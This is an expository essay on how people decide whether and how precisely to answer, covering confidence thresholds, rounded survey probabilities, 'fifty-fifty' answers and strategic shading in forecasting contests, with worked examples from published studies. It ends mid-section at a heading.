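When a panellist doesn't respond, an observer can't tell whether she has no answer or has one she doesn't trust. Psychologists who study memory and general knowledge can distinguish these cases by making people answer every question, asking how sure they are of each answer, and then letting them choose which answers to stand by.

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a 60-question test, with questions such as who was the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. They first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and give the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same test again, but could leave questions blank at no cost. In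 this second round, a right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong answer cost about half the students one shekel and the others ten.

Students who wrote their own answers to 60 questions got 47% right when they had to answer everything. When they could leave blanks and each mistake cost one shekel, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38% of all 60 questions correctly. They knew no more than before, and had withheld some right answers along with wrong ones.

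### A private threshold

Koriat and Goldsmith explain this with a simple model. A person thinks of her best answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that credence reaches her own threshold. To estimate each student's threshold, they looked for the value that best separated the answers the student gave from those she withheld. One threshold per student accounted for 92% of the decisions. In the first round, students had an average credence of 0.89 in the answers they went on to give in the second round, and 0.29 in those they withheld.

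Students who faced the larger penalty set a higher threshold, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.61 for the other students. They had also done slightly better in the first round. After adjustment for that difference, the larger penalty raised the share of correct answers among those students gave from 81% to 89%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

Each further gain in accuracy tends to require giving up more right answers than the last. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person has credences spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answers only when her credence is above c. She answers a fraction 1 − c of the questions, and (1 + c)/2 of those answers are right, so she answers (1 − c)(1 + c)/2 = (1 − c²)/2 of all the questions correctly.

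| Threshold | Questions answered | Given answers that are right | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

Raising the confidence threshold for answering from zero to 50% increases the accuracy of the answers given by 25 percentage points, but reduces the share of all questions answered correctly by 12.5 points. Raising it from 50% to 90% increases accuracy by another 20 points, but reduces the share answered correctly by another 28. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern when they simulated a person who used eleven levels of confidence.

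The number of right answers that a confidence threshold removes also depends on how the credences are spread. If a calibrated person is always either certain that her answer is right or certain that it is wrong, a threshold removes only wrong answers. If all her credences are 0.5, a 90% threshold removes every answer, including the roughly half that are right.

### The penalty that sets a threshold

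A collector who wants people to use a particular threshold, t, can choose a penalty that makes it worth their while. Let a right answer earn 1 point, silence earn 0 and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. Someone with credence p who answers can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A person who is 95% sure can expect to gain half a point by answering, and one who is 80% sure can expect to lose one point.

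Conversely, a penalty of k points sets the threshold at k/(1 + k). To earn the most, the students should have used thresholds of 0.50 under the smaller penalty and 0.91 under the larger one, but they used about 0.61 and 0.84. They raised their threshold when the penalty was larger, but not by enough. One possible reason is that Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay for losses, so a student who expected to finish below zero had little to lose from another mistake.

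The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two payoffs. It is still 90% if a right answer earns a tenth of a point and a mistake loses nine-tenths. A panellist who would get almost no credit for being right but would look foolish if wrong faces a threshold close to 100%, even if the questioner asks only for things she is "very confident" of.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed writing such thresholds into tests of language models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is a threshold of zero, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that sometimes says "I don't know". They suggest stating the threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions, for example a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 with a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points respectively.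 A tester can then vary the threshold and check whether the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines when it is below.

The collector learns much less from the penalty rule than from a proper scoring rule. People with credences of 0.91 and 0.999 both answer, and the collector can't tell them apart. But people only have to decide whether to answer, and they can do that without putting a number on their credence.

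### When confidence misleads

A threshold screens out answers that people doubt, but how often those answers are wrong depends on the questions. Koriat and Goldsmith showed this in a second experiment with 30 students. They mixed ordinary questions with some that tend to make people confident in a wrong answer. For instance, many people are sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

Letting students leave questions blank raised their accuracy from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions. On the deceptive ones, it raised accuracy only from 12% to 21%, although the students needed 50% to break even. Difficulty doesn't explain the smaller gain, because accuracy rose from 11% to 63% on other questions that were just as hard.

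The students were about equally careful with both kinds of question, using a threshold of 0.68 for the ordinary ones and 0.63 for the deceptive ones. But on the deceptive questions, their confidence was almost useless for judging which answers were right. Someone who saw only the answers they chose to give, without an answer key, could not have known this.

### Choosing how precise to be

People who are unsure can also give a vaguer answer. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) asked students 40 questions about quantities and dates, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students first answered each question twice, once with a narrow range (or an exact figure) and once with a range about five times as wide on average. They then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers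 to give.

In the first experiment, 32% of the narrow answers and 75% of the wide ones were right. A student who cared only about being right would always have chosen the wide answer, but the 40 students chose the narrow one 41% of the time. They chose fairly sensibly, since the narrow answer was right half the time when they gave it and would have been right only 21% of the time when they gave the wide one.

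A second experiment added confidence ratings, and a third added money. Students earned one shekel for a correct wide answer and lost one for any wrong answer. A correct narrow answer earned them two shekels on some questions and five on others. They gave narrow answers to 19% of the two-shekel questions and 29% of the five-shekel ones. Goldsmith and colleagues estimated that the higher reward lowered, from 0.74 to 0.58, the confidence students needed to give a narrow answer.

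Someone trying to earn the most would instead compare the expected values of the two answers. When a correct narrow answer pays two shekels, the narrow answer is worth 3 × (credence in the narrow answer) − 1, and the wide one 2 × (credence in the wide answer) − 1. If her credences are 0.6 and 0.8, the narrow answer is worth 0.8 shekels and the wide one 0.6, so she should give the narrow one. A student with a threshold of 0.74 would give the wide one, because 0.6 is below it. Goldsmith and colleagues found that a threshold on the narrow answer alone correctly predicted about 90% of the choices, whereas a rule that used the ratio of the two credences predicted 76%. People seem to check whether they are sure enough of the narrow answer, and give the wide one if they aren't.

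Goldsmith and colleagues also had five people think aloud while answering ten of the questions however they liked. The participants tended to choose round units, such as decades, five-year spans or tens of metres. Asked how old President Kennedy was when he was assassinated, which was 46, a person might settle on "a bit over 40" and then widen it to "between 40 and 45". Some people said "I don't know" even though they could surely have given a range wide enough to be almost certain to be right.

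The 2002 model doesn't allow for that last response, because it assumes that people will keep widening an answer until they are confident enough. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, therefore added a second requirement, that an answer be informative enough to be worth giving. Someone who knows very little can't meet both requirements, so she has to give a narrower answer than she trusts or say that she doesn't know. On this account, people coarsen and withhold answers because of the same lack of confidence, and they switch to withholding when the only answer they trust is too vague to be worth giving.

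### A narrow miss or a wide hit

People have good reason to avoid very vague answers, because recipients often dislike them. In one of the studies in Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Although they also learned that the correct number was 159, 90% of them preferred the narrower range, which didn't include it.

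Yaniv and Foster think that people judge an error against the precision of the claim. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), they compare John, who promises to be at a meeting at 5:00, with Bill, who promises to come at "fivish". Both turn up at 5:15, but John seems later. If T is the true value, m the middle of the range and g its width, the error relative to the claimed precision is |T − m|/g. For informativeness they use the logarithm of the width, so that going from 10 to 20 matters as much as going from 100 to 200. Adding the two gives a penalty, where lower is better:

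|T − m|/g + a × ln g.

The weight a measures how much the receiver cares about informativeness. The narrow UN estimate has a midpoint of 145, which is off by 14, and a width of 10, so its error term is 14/10 = 1.4. The wide estimate's midpoint is off by 16 and its width is 250, so its error term is 16/250 = 0.064. The wide range is 25 times as wide, and ln 25 is 3.22, so the narrow range scores better if a is more than (1.4 − 0.064)/3.22, or about 0.42.

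The formula also implies a best width for the person giving the estimate. If she expects to be off by E on average, her expected penalty is E/g + a × ln g, which is lowest when the width g equals E/a. With a weight a of 0.6, someone who expects her guess at a date to be off by six years should give a ten-year range. If her errors follow a bell curve, that range will contain the true date only about half the time. She may know exactly how uncertain she is and still give a range that looks overprecise, because she is using its width to show how large an error to expect.

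In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 44 students to answer 42 questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The students chose from scales that ran from the whole possible range down to an exact figure, and their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. Another 43 students had to give ranges that they were 95% sure of. Those ranges weren't significantly wider, and only 43% of them contained the truth.

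Other receivers may well want something different. In *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (2015), researchers asked people what they would pay for various price forecasts. Their answers depended most on whether the range contained the price, and next on how wide the range was. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that a wide range can look uninformative before the outcome is known but like a good forecast afterwards, because it allowed for so many outcomes. The participants in the UN study preferred the narrow range even though they knew the outcome, but their choice had no consequences, and "50 to 300" is an unusually unhelpful answer. Someone deciding how much grain to store has more reason to care whether the price will stay inside the range.

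### Why say "around"?

A listener can sometimes learn more from a vague word than from a precise range. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, imagine someone who went to a party and didn't count the guests. She is certain there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 is most likely, and gives 60 to 80 an 80% chance. If she says "between 40 and 100", she can't be wrong, but the listener won't learn that she favours the middle. If she says "between 60 and 80", she excludes numbers to which she gives a 20% chance. She could add that she is 80% confident, but people seldom talk like that. "Around 70" excludes nothing outright and conveys that numbers near 70 are more likely.

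In their account, the listener knows that "around 70" means some range centred on 70, but doesn't know how wide it is. Suppose she thinks "within 10", "within 20" and "within 30" are equally likely meanings, and has no prior view about the number of guests. A total of 75 fits all three meanings, 85 fits two and 95 fits only one, so she should consider 75 three times as likely as 95. If she weights every number from 40 to 100 this way, she gets a 51% chance that there were between 60 and 80 guests. If she had instead heard "between 40 and 100", and treated every number in that range as equally likely, she would put the chance at 34%. The speaker puts it at 80%, so "around 70" brings her closer to the speaker's belief than "between 40 and 100" does.

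The best expression leaves the listener's probabilities closest to the speaker's. A speaker who considers every number from 40 to 100 equally likely should say "between 40 and 100", because "around 70" would suggest that numbers near 70 are more likely than the rest. "Around" suits a speaker who thinks values near one number are the most likely.

A forecaster who says "around 2035" may be in that position, and her answer is a fair summary of what she believes. But if the milestone arrives in 2041, she and her critics can disagree about whether that counts as "around 2035", and no scoring rule can settle it. She could have avoided this by giving probabilities for several years, which would show the same peak and let others score her forecast.

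### Forecasts without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, and in the ones with payments the students knew that someone would soon mark their work. Yaniv and Foster point out that the rewards for an estimate normally come at different times, because the listener can tell at once whether it is informative but learns only later whether it is accurate. A forecast about AI in 2060 can't be checked for decades, which should tempt people to be more precise than their knowledge allows. But fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues should tempt them to be vague or say nothing. We can't tell from these experiments which temptation is stronger for AI forecasters, because the experimenters chose the rewards.

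A high threshold probably also excludes more useful answers in forecasting than in a quiz. When Koriat and Goldsmith's students wrote their own answers, 58% of their confidence ratings were 0% or 100%. People generally know who the first emperor of Rome was or know that they don't, so leaving blanks loses few right answers. Forecasts of AI milestones are seldom so clear-cut, and a 90% threshold would exclude many that are as good as the evidence allows.

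It is also hard to know whether AI forecasts are more like the ordinary questions or the deceptive ones. The LessWrong commenter who would have been shocked to see AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem so soon may just have been unlucky, or may have made the same kind of mistake as people who confidently name Sydney as Australia's capital. If confidence is a poor guide to what will happen in this field, someone who collects only forecasts held with 90% confidence will get fewer answers without getting much better ones.

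The confidence threshold is more likely to carry over to forecasting, because it concerns the decision to answer rather than the source of the answer. Students used a threshold both when they could leave blanks and when they chose between a narrow and a wide answer, and in both cases they moved it when the rewards changed. Forecasters probably do something similar, though the collector can't see their rewards. Grading forecasts that can be checked within a year or two would at least show whether the confident ones come true more often, but forecasters whose confidence tracks their accuracy on next year's milestones may still be badly wrong about 2060.

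## Why survey answers pile up at round percentages

Unlike these experiments, surveys about the future usually pay nothing for accuracy, and nobody can check the answers until later. The US Health and Retirement Study (HRS) shows how people answer under those conditions, because its interviewers have asked the same people for many probabilities. They interview Americans aged about 50 and over every two years, and since 2002 they have asked for the chance of various events on a scale from 0 to 100. Some questions are about the person's own life, such as whether she will live to 75. Others are about the country, such as whether it will have an economic depression within ten years.

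Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied the answers from 2002 to 2014. People could give any whole number, but their answers heaped at multiples of 10 and 5. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, an earlier version of the article, list the answers to each question. These are the results for three of them, as percentages of all responses:

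| Answer | Live to 75 | US depression within 10 years | Leave any inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 76.3 |
| 50 | 21.9 | 23.4 | 5.3 |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 9.8 |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 2.1 |
| 5, 15, 85 or 95 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 35, 45, 55 or 65 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Any other number | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| No answer | 3.8 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

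On the depression question, only about one answer in 80 was not a multiple of 5. On average, 25 and 75 each made up about 4% of the answers, roughly twelve times as many as 35, 45, 55 and 65 did. Where answers pile up also depends on the subject. Most people were certain whether they would leave an inheritance, and few said 50.

About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle. Such a person might distinguish 2% from 5% but never say anything between 40% and 50%. Only about 5% of respondents did the reverse.

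Rounding seems to be a lasting habit. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories by the most precise answer they gave, from those who answered nothing to those who used numbers such as 37. About 80% of people stayed in the same category or moved to a neighbouring one from one wave of interviews to the next, and 78% did so between 2002 and 2014. People with more education and higher cognitive test scores tended to round less.

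### One person's 50 and another's

People's rounding habits are fairly stable, so an analyst can use a person's other answers to judge what she means by a round number. Giustinelli and colleagues first work out how finely each person answers questions on each subject (health, personal finances and the economy), treating the middle of the scale separately from its two ends. They then replace every answer with an interval that should contain the person's credence.

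Suppose Dora gives a 50% chance of a depression, and her other answers about the economy are 5, 30, 60 and 85. Two of those four are multiples of 5 near the ends of the scale and two are multiples of 10 in the middle, so the method assumes that she rounds to the nearest 5 or finer near the ends and to the nearest 10 or finer in the middle. It therefore treats her 5 as 2.5 to 7.5, her 30 as 25 to 35, and her 50 as 45 to 55.

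Evan has only answered 0, 50 or 100 percent. If he rounded to the nearest of the three, his 50 would mean a probability between 25 and 75 percent. But under this method, the analyst allows that someone with Evan's pattern of answers may round by any amount, and so reads his 50 as anything from 0 to 100 percent, which provides no information. If Evan had also used 25 and 75, but nothing finer, the analyst would read his 50 as 37.5 to 62.5 percent.

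The method's worse error is to treat someone's rounding as finer than it is. If Dora actually rounds to the nearest 20, her credence may lie outside her interval, whereas if she rounds to the nearest 5 everywhere, the interval is wider than necessary but still contains her credence. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore require at least two sufficiently fine answers before they put someone in a finer category. They had an average of 107 answers per person, so they could usually find two. They later checked the method against answers from 2016.

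### Vague beliefs and simple answers

The intervals describe how much people round but not why. In 2010, Manski and Molinari suggested two reasons. People may have a fairly exact belief, such as 47%, and round it to 50% to simplify it for the interviewer. Or they may have only a vague belief, which a round number conveys better than an exact one, though the most honest answer might be "somewhere between 30% and 70%".

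People give finer answers near 0 and 100, which fits both accounts. Someone who wants to be only as exact as necessary has more reason to separate 1% from 5%, which is five times as likely, than 51% from 55%. Beliefs may also be less vague near the ends. If a person bases her estimate on 100 similar cases, its standard error, a measure of how far it is likely to be off, is √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the probability. That is 5 percentage points when p is 0.5 and 1.4 when p is 0.02.

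In July 2024, a household survey by Germany's central bank asked for the probability that inflation over the next year would fall in each of several ranges. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, report that 92% of the 2,972 households in the sample used only multiples of five. The survey then asked households that had rounded what their main reason was, and 2,174 answered. Of those, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations. Another 24% wanted to simplify their answer, 14% were uncertain about it, and 7% wanted to save time.

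That seems to count against vague beliefs as the main cause, but people could choose only one reason, and someone whose belief is no finer than "about 20%" can truthfully say that 20% is her actual expectation. Dovern and Glas also compared these reasons with how widely people had spread their probabilities over the inflation ranges. Households that rounded more had wider spreads, as one would expect if rounding and uncertainty went together. But households that said they rounded because they were uncertain had about the same spread as those that gave other reasons. People may not know why they round, or a single choice may not capture their reasons.

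People also use round numbers when they don't know the exact value and want to commit themselves less. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, notes that listeners usually hear round numbers as approximate. Saying 50 when the figure is 52 is therefore usually fine, but saying 52 when it is 50 can seem misleading. A survey respondent who says "50%" may expect the interviewer to hear "about 50%", but the interviewer's form has no place to record the "about". This explanation draws on research into language in general, and HRS researchers did not test whether respondents meant their answers this way.

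### When "fifty-fifty" means "no idea"

Vagueness and simplicity explain why people prefer round numbers, but 50 is more popular than other round numbers, even for events that are plainly unlikely. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys about risks such as dying from breast cancer and found a "blip" at 50. They think that some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea, and that the survey records this as a probability. In their two studies, the blip appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves, but not when the scale listed the possible answers.

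That result shows the blip depends on the format, but it doesn't show that the list gave people better-founded beliefs. Someone who has no idea may just pick another number from the list. Her answer then looks like everyone else's, so the analyst can no longer tell that she was guessing.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested more directly whether people answer 50% when they don't know. They asked 1,020 people for the chance that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't really know. People were more likely to say "don't know" about an answer of 50% than about other answers. The "don't know" answers were also less closely related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists, all of which should affect a person's chance of survival. So at least some of these answers contain less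 information than the others, though the finding doesn't show that every 50% is uninformative.

People who know little about a subject may well either give no answer or say "fifty-fifty", and the Health and Retirement Study (HRS) answers are consistent with this. When interviewers asked for the chance that mutual funds would outpace the cost of living over ten years, 28% of people gave no answer and another 18% said 50%. When they asked about the chance of leaving an inheritance, 2% gave no answer and 5% said 50%. Some of the 50% answers may be careful estimates.

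### Doubting one's own reasoning

A person can also have plenty of information but doubt that she has combined it into the right probability, which economists call *cognitive uncertainty*. Enke and Graeber found in 2023 that people with more cognitive uncertainty give probabilities closer to 50%. If the evidence justifies 80%, someone unsure that she has weighed it correctly might say 65%. If 65% is what she now believes, she isn't shading her answer, even though it looks that way.

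Cognitive uncertainty explains why answers fall too near the middle better than it explains why they pile up at exactly 50. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Fooling Yourself* about their experiment, in which people returned to exactly 0.5 without good reason. In the main, story-based version, 128 participants tried to identify which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They gave a probability at the start and again after each of ten clues, and a proper scoring rule determined their pay.

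The participants knew how the computer chose the clues. Each clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of pointing to the innocent one, and a 25% chance of mentioning neither. A clue that names a suspect therefore multiplies the odds that he is guilty by 0.45/0.30, or 1.5. If the odds started even and three more clues point to him than to the other suspect, the odds are 1.5³ to 1, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. A clue that mentions neither suspect should leave the probability at 77%.

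Many participants instead went back to exactly 0.5 after a useless clue. Albertazzi and colleagues looked for the simple rule that best matched each person's answers. For 37% of people, that rule was to weigh the useful clues but return to 0.5 after every useless one. The share was 22% in a second version that replaced the story with coloured balls drawn from an urn, and 9% in a third that kept the story but replaced the useless clues with a message that there was no new information. 0.5 was also a convenient round number in the third version, so convenience alone can't explain the resets.

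People may report 0.5 because it is the safest answer when they find several probabilities plausible. Suppose a participant thinks the chance that a suspect is guilty could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and wants her worst possible expected score to be as good as it can be. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a report of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25 whatever the chance is. If she reports 0.6 and the chance is really 40%, her expected score is 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28. So she should report 0.5, even though most of her range lies above it.

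If her range were 60% to 80%, the safest report would be 60%, with a worst-case expected score of 0.24. The explanation therefore works only if a useless clue makes people so unsure that an even chance seems plausible again. Albertazzi and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens, and offer it only as a possibility.

The participants' next answers suggest that resetting to 0.5 was more than a way to play safe for one round. When a useful clue followed a reset, people in the story version gave probabilities that were, on average, about 19 points from what they would have given by updating their earlier belief. They were only about 4 points from what they would have given by updating from 0.5, a gap small enough to be chance. Their credence itself may have moved to 0.5, and if it did, a proper scoring rule can't recover the earlier one.

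Resets like these would also make people slower to reach a confidence threshold. Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who kept receiving clues until they were 90% sure of one suspect. The median person needed 39 clues with the reset rates from the story version, compared with 28 when messages saying there was no information replaced the useless clues. A survey that accepts only answers held with at least 90% confidence would miss many of the people who reset for longer, even though they had seen the same evidence.

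### The effort of finding an exact number

Rounding also saves work. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026), in *Rounding Up*, separated this reason for rounding from uncertainty about the future, using 17,328 forecasts from 293 people. Participants predicted inflation in a simulated economy, one and two periods ahead, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They answered in hundredths of a percentage point, and McMahon and colleagues counted multiples of ten as rounded. Participants rounded about 48% of their forecasts.

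The experimenters made inflation harder to predict in some economies by using larger random shocks. In some sessions, they made an answer easier to work out by giving people a simulated central bank's forecast as a starting point. People rounded more when the shocks were larger and when they weren't shown the bank's forecast. For forecasts one period ahead, McMahon and colleagues attribute 58% to 69% of the explained rounding to the difficulty of working out an answer and the rest to the shocks. For forecasts two periods ahead, the share they attribute to that difficulty is 75% to 86%.

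These are shares of the rounding that the two factors together explain, not of all rounding. The central bank's forecast may have done more than save effort, because it also gave people information about where inflation was heading. The participants were forecasting a quantity, so these shares might differ for forecasts of probabilities.

Practice seems to help outside the laboratory too. In a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, respondents rounded about 45% of their inflation forecasts when they were new and about 30% after ten months. In their first month, people who rounded predicted inflation about 7 percentage points higher than people who didn't. Rounding errors cancel only if people are about as likely to round up as down, but someone who isn't sure whether 2% or 3% is reasonable may say 5% or 10%, and rarely rounds down to zero.

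### Professional forecasters with few, round categories

Professional economic forecasters also round, but among them rounding is associated with understating uncertainty. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, studied surveys by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Each forecaster divides 100% among ranges of possible values for inflation, growth or unemployment, which produces a histogram whose variance measures the forecaster's stated uncertainty. In about three-quarters of the histograms, most of the probabilities were multiples of five.

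Forecasters who rounded typically put probability on about four ranges, while the others used about twice as many. The rounders' histograms had about half the variance, so they expressed considerably more certainty. But Glas and Hartmann found no clear difference in the size of the two groups' errors.

They compared certainty with accuracy by dividing each forecaster's average squared error by the average variance of her histograms. A ratio of 1 means that she was about as far off as she expected, and a higher ratio suggests overprecision. For forecasts a year or more ahead, the ratio averaged well above 1, but it was much closer to 1 for non-rounders than for rounders. In the last few months before the outcome, the two groups had similar ratios, and forecasters often overstated their uncertainty.

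Rounding accounts for little of the difference in variance between rounders and non-rounders. When Glas and Hartmann rounded the non-rounders' histograms to multiples of five, the variance fell by only 7% to 11%. They suspect that rounders rely more on judgement and non-rounders more on formal models. When the European Central Bank asked its forecasters in 2008, 79% said that their probabilities came from judgement, which is close to the share who rounded. The bank hasn't published the individual answers, so outsiders can't check whether they were the same people. Public forecasters can have strategic reasons to be vague, but these surveys are anonymous, so reputation probably isn't why people round.

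The width of the answer ranges also mattered. In 2014 the Philadelphia survey narrowed its inflation ranges from about one percentage point to half a point. Forecasters would have needed twice as many ranges to cover the same outcomes, but they went from using about four to about five, so their histograms covered about 2.5 points instead of 4. They appeared to have become more certain about inflation, largely because the form had changed.

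Round answers can't serve as a general measure of doubt. In German households, people who rounded more also spread their probabilities more widely, but professional forecasters who rounded more spread theirs less widely. Anyone who gave less weight to round answers because they seemed uncertain would underweight the professionals who expressed less uncertainty.

### What an analyst loses by taking 50 literally

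Giustinelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people who round to the nearest 25. One thinks she has a 40% chance of living past 75, the other thinks she has a 60% chance, and both say 50. The second works longer hours because she expects to live longer. An analyst who takes their answers literally thinks they have the same expectation, and may conclude that the second likes work more. If they instead thought their chances were 37% and 38%, the first would say 25 and the second would say 50, so a one-point difference would look like a 25-point difference.

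The same thing can happen when a survey asks one person twice. If she raises her probability that a milestone will arrive by 2035 from 54% to 56%, and rounds to the nearest ten, her answer jumps from 50% to 60%. A reader might think she had changed her mind by ten points and look for news that explains it.

Averaging over more people helps if some round up and others round down, but it doesn't remove answers that weren't meant as probabilities. Suppose 80 people give an unlikely event a 5% chance on average, and 20 people say 50 because they have no idea. The average of all the answers is 14%, nearly three times the average among people with an opinion. Deleting every 50 would fix this example, but it would also delete the answers of anyone who had good reason to think the chance was even. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) instead looked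 for a way to redistribute the excess 50s among the other answers, which requires an assumption about what those people would otherwise have said.

Reading answers as intervals is more cautious, but the intervals can be very wide. Dora's 50 means 45 to 55 and Evan's means 0 to 100, so their average credence could be anywhere from 22.5% to 77.5%. The literal average, 50%, looks far more informative than the two answers are. How much rounding reduces accuracy is a separate question, which requires forecasts with known outcomes.

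Few surveys about AI could use the HRS method, because three answers reveal little about a person's rounding habits. Survey designers can ask for the missing information instead. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting people give either a single percentage or a range, so that they can show how vague their beliefs are. Bruine de Bruin and Carman's follow-up question is even simpler. It would let Evan answer 50% and then add that he didn't know.

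## Contests and reputations that reward a vaguer forecast

Evan says 50% because he has no more precise belief to report. A forecaster who does have a precise credence may still report something else if that serves her better. Payment by a proper scoring rule removes most of this temptation. But Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that people outside the laboratory seldom pay forecasters that way. More often they run a contest and give a prize to whoever has the best total score, so an entrant cares only about finishing first.

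Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that someone who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate, reporting a probability closer to zero or one than her credence. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that the incentive to misreport need not fade in contests with many events, as many people had assumed it would, and that the best forecaster may have reason to report a probability less extreme than her credence. They call this hedging, and earlier sections call it shading.

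### How a leader protects her lead

In the main example, every event is like the toss of a biased coin. One forecaster knows each coin's bias, but her rivals don't, so their honest forecast is always 50%. The contest uses the Brier score.

Suppose Fay knows that each of ten independent events has a 90% chance of happening, and her only rival, Gus, says 50% every time. The forecaster with the lower total penalty wins. Gus's total is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 whatever happens. If Fay says 90% every time, each event that happens adds 0.01 to her total and each one that doesn't adds 0.81. If she says 70%, those amounts are 0.09 and 0.49.

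| Events that happen | Probability | Fay's total if she says 90% | Fay's total if she says 70% | Gus's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0.90 | 1.30 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 19.4% | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 2.50 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 1.1% | 3.30 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% | 4.10 or more | 2.90 or more | 2.50 |

If Fay is honest, she ties with Gus when seven events happen and loses when fewer do. If she says 70% instead, she wins at seven and ties at six. Counting a tie as half a win, shading raises her chance of winning from 95.9% to 99.3%, but also raises her expected penalty from 0.9 to 1.3. She is so far ahead that she can usually win with a less accurate forecast, and each surprise now raises her penalty by half as much. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that runs down the clock when it is winning.

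Their theorem covers contests with many rivals, as long as everyone else reports almost honestly. The leader moves halfway from her credence to the others' 50%. She still wins every contest that an almost honest report would have won, and she also wins some that it would have lost. For events with a 90% chance, they say this holds with 32 or more events. If Fay were certain that Gus would stay at 50%, she could go much further and say 51%. She would then win whenever at least six of the ten events happened, which is 99.8% of the time, and the organiser would learn almost nothing from the best forecaster in the contest.

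But the gain from shading a forecast can be tiny. If Gus always says 50%, an honest Fay would lose a 32-event contest about once in 1,200 tries. If she said 70% instead, she would lose about once in 180,000. The theorem shows that honesty isn't her best strategy, but a real forecaster might not bother to shade her forecasts to raise her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

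### Why weaker entrants may exaggerate

Gus has the opposite problem, because he will probably lose unless something unusual happens. Suppose there is one event with a 90% chance, and Fay says 100%. If Gus says 50%, he wins only when the event fails, which is 10% of the time. If he instead tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, he says 100% half the time and ties with Fay, which gives him an even chance of winning. The other half of the time he says 0% and wins if the event fails. His chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%. Fay has to say 100%, because any lower forecast would lose whenever Gus guessed right. Monroe and colleagues show that neither can do better by changing strategy if the other doesn't.

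Wild guessing works less well over a longer contest. If Gus guessed 0% or 100% at random on all ten events while Fay honestly said 90%, he would win less than 1% of the time, compared with 4.1% if he stayed at 50%. Monroe and colleagues did not find a form of exaggeration that helped the weaker forecasters when there were many events, and they conjecture that none exists as the number of events grows without limit.

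They expect even good forecasters to exaggerate in a crowded contest. Someone with many equally skilled rivals has to beat the best of their scores, which will probably include some luck, so she needs some luck too. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who used a strategic entry to win a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. An organiser who wants accurate forecasts gets numbers that aren't the winner's best estimates, and the winner has spent some of his effort on predicting his rivals.

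### When two rivals are nearly honest

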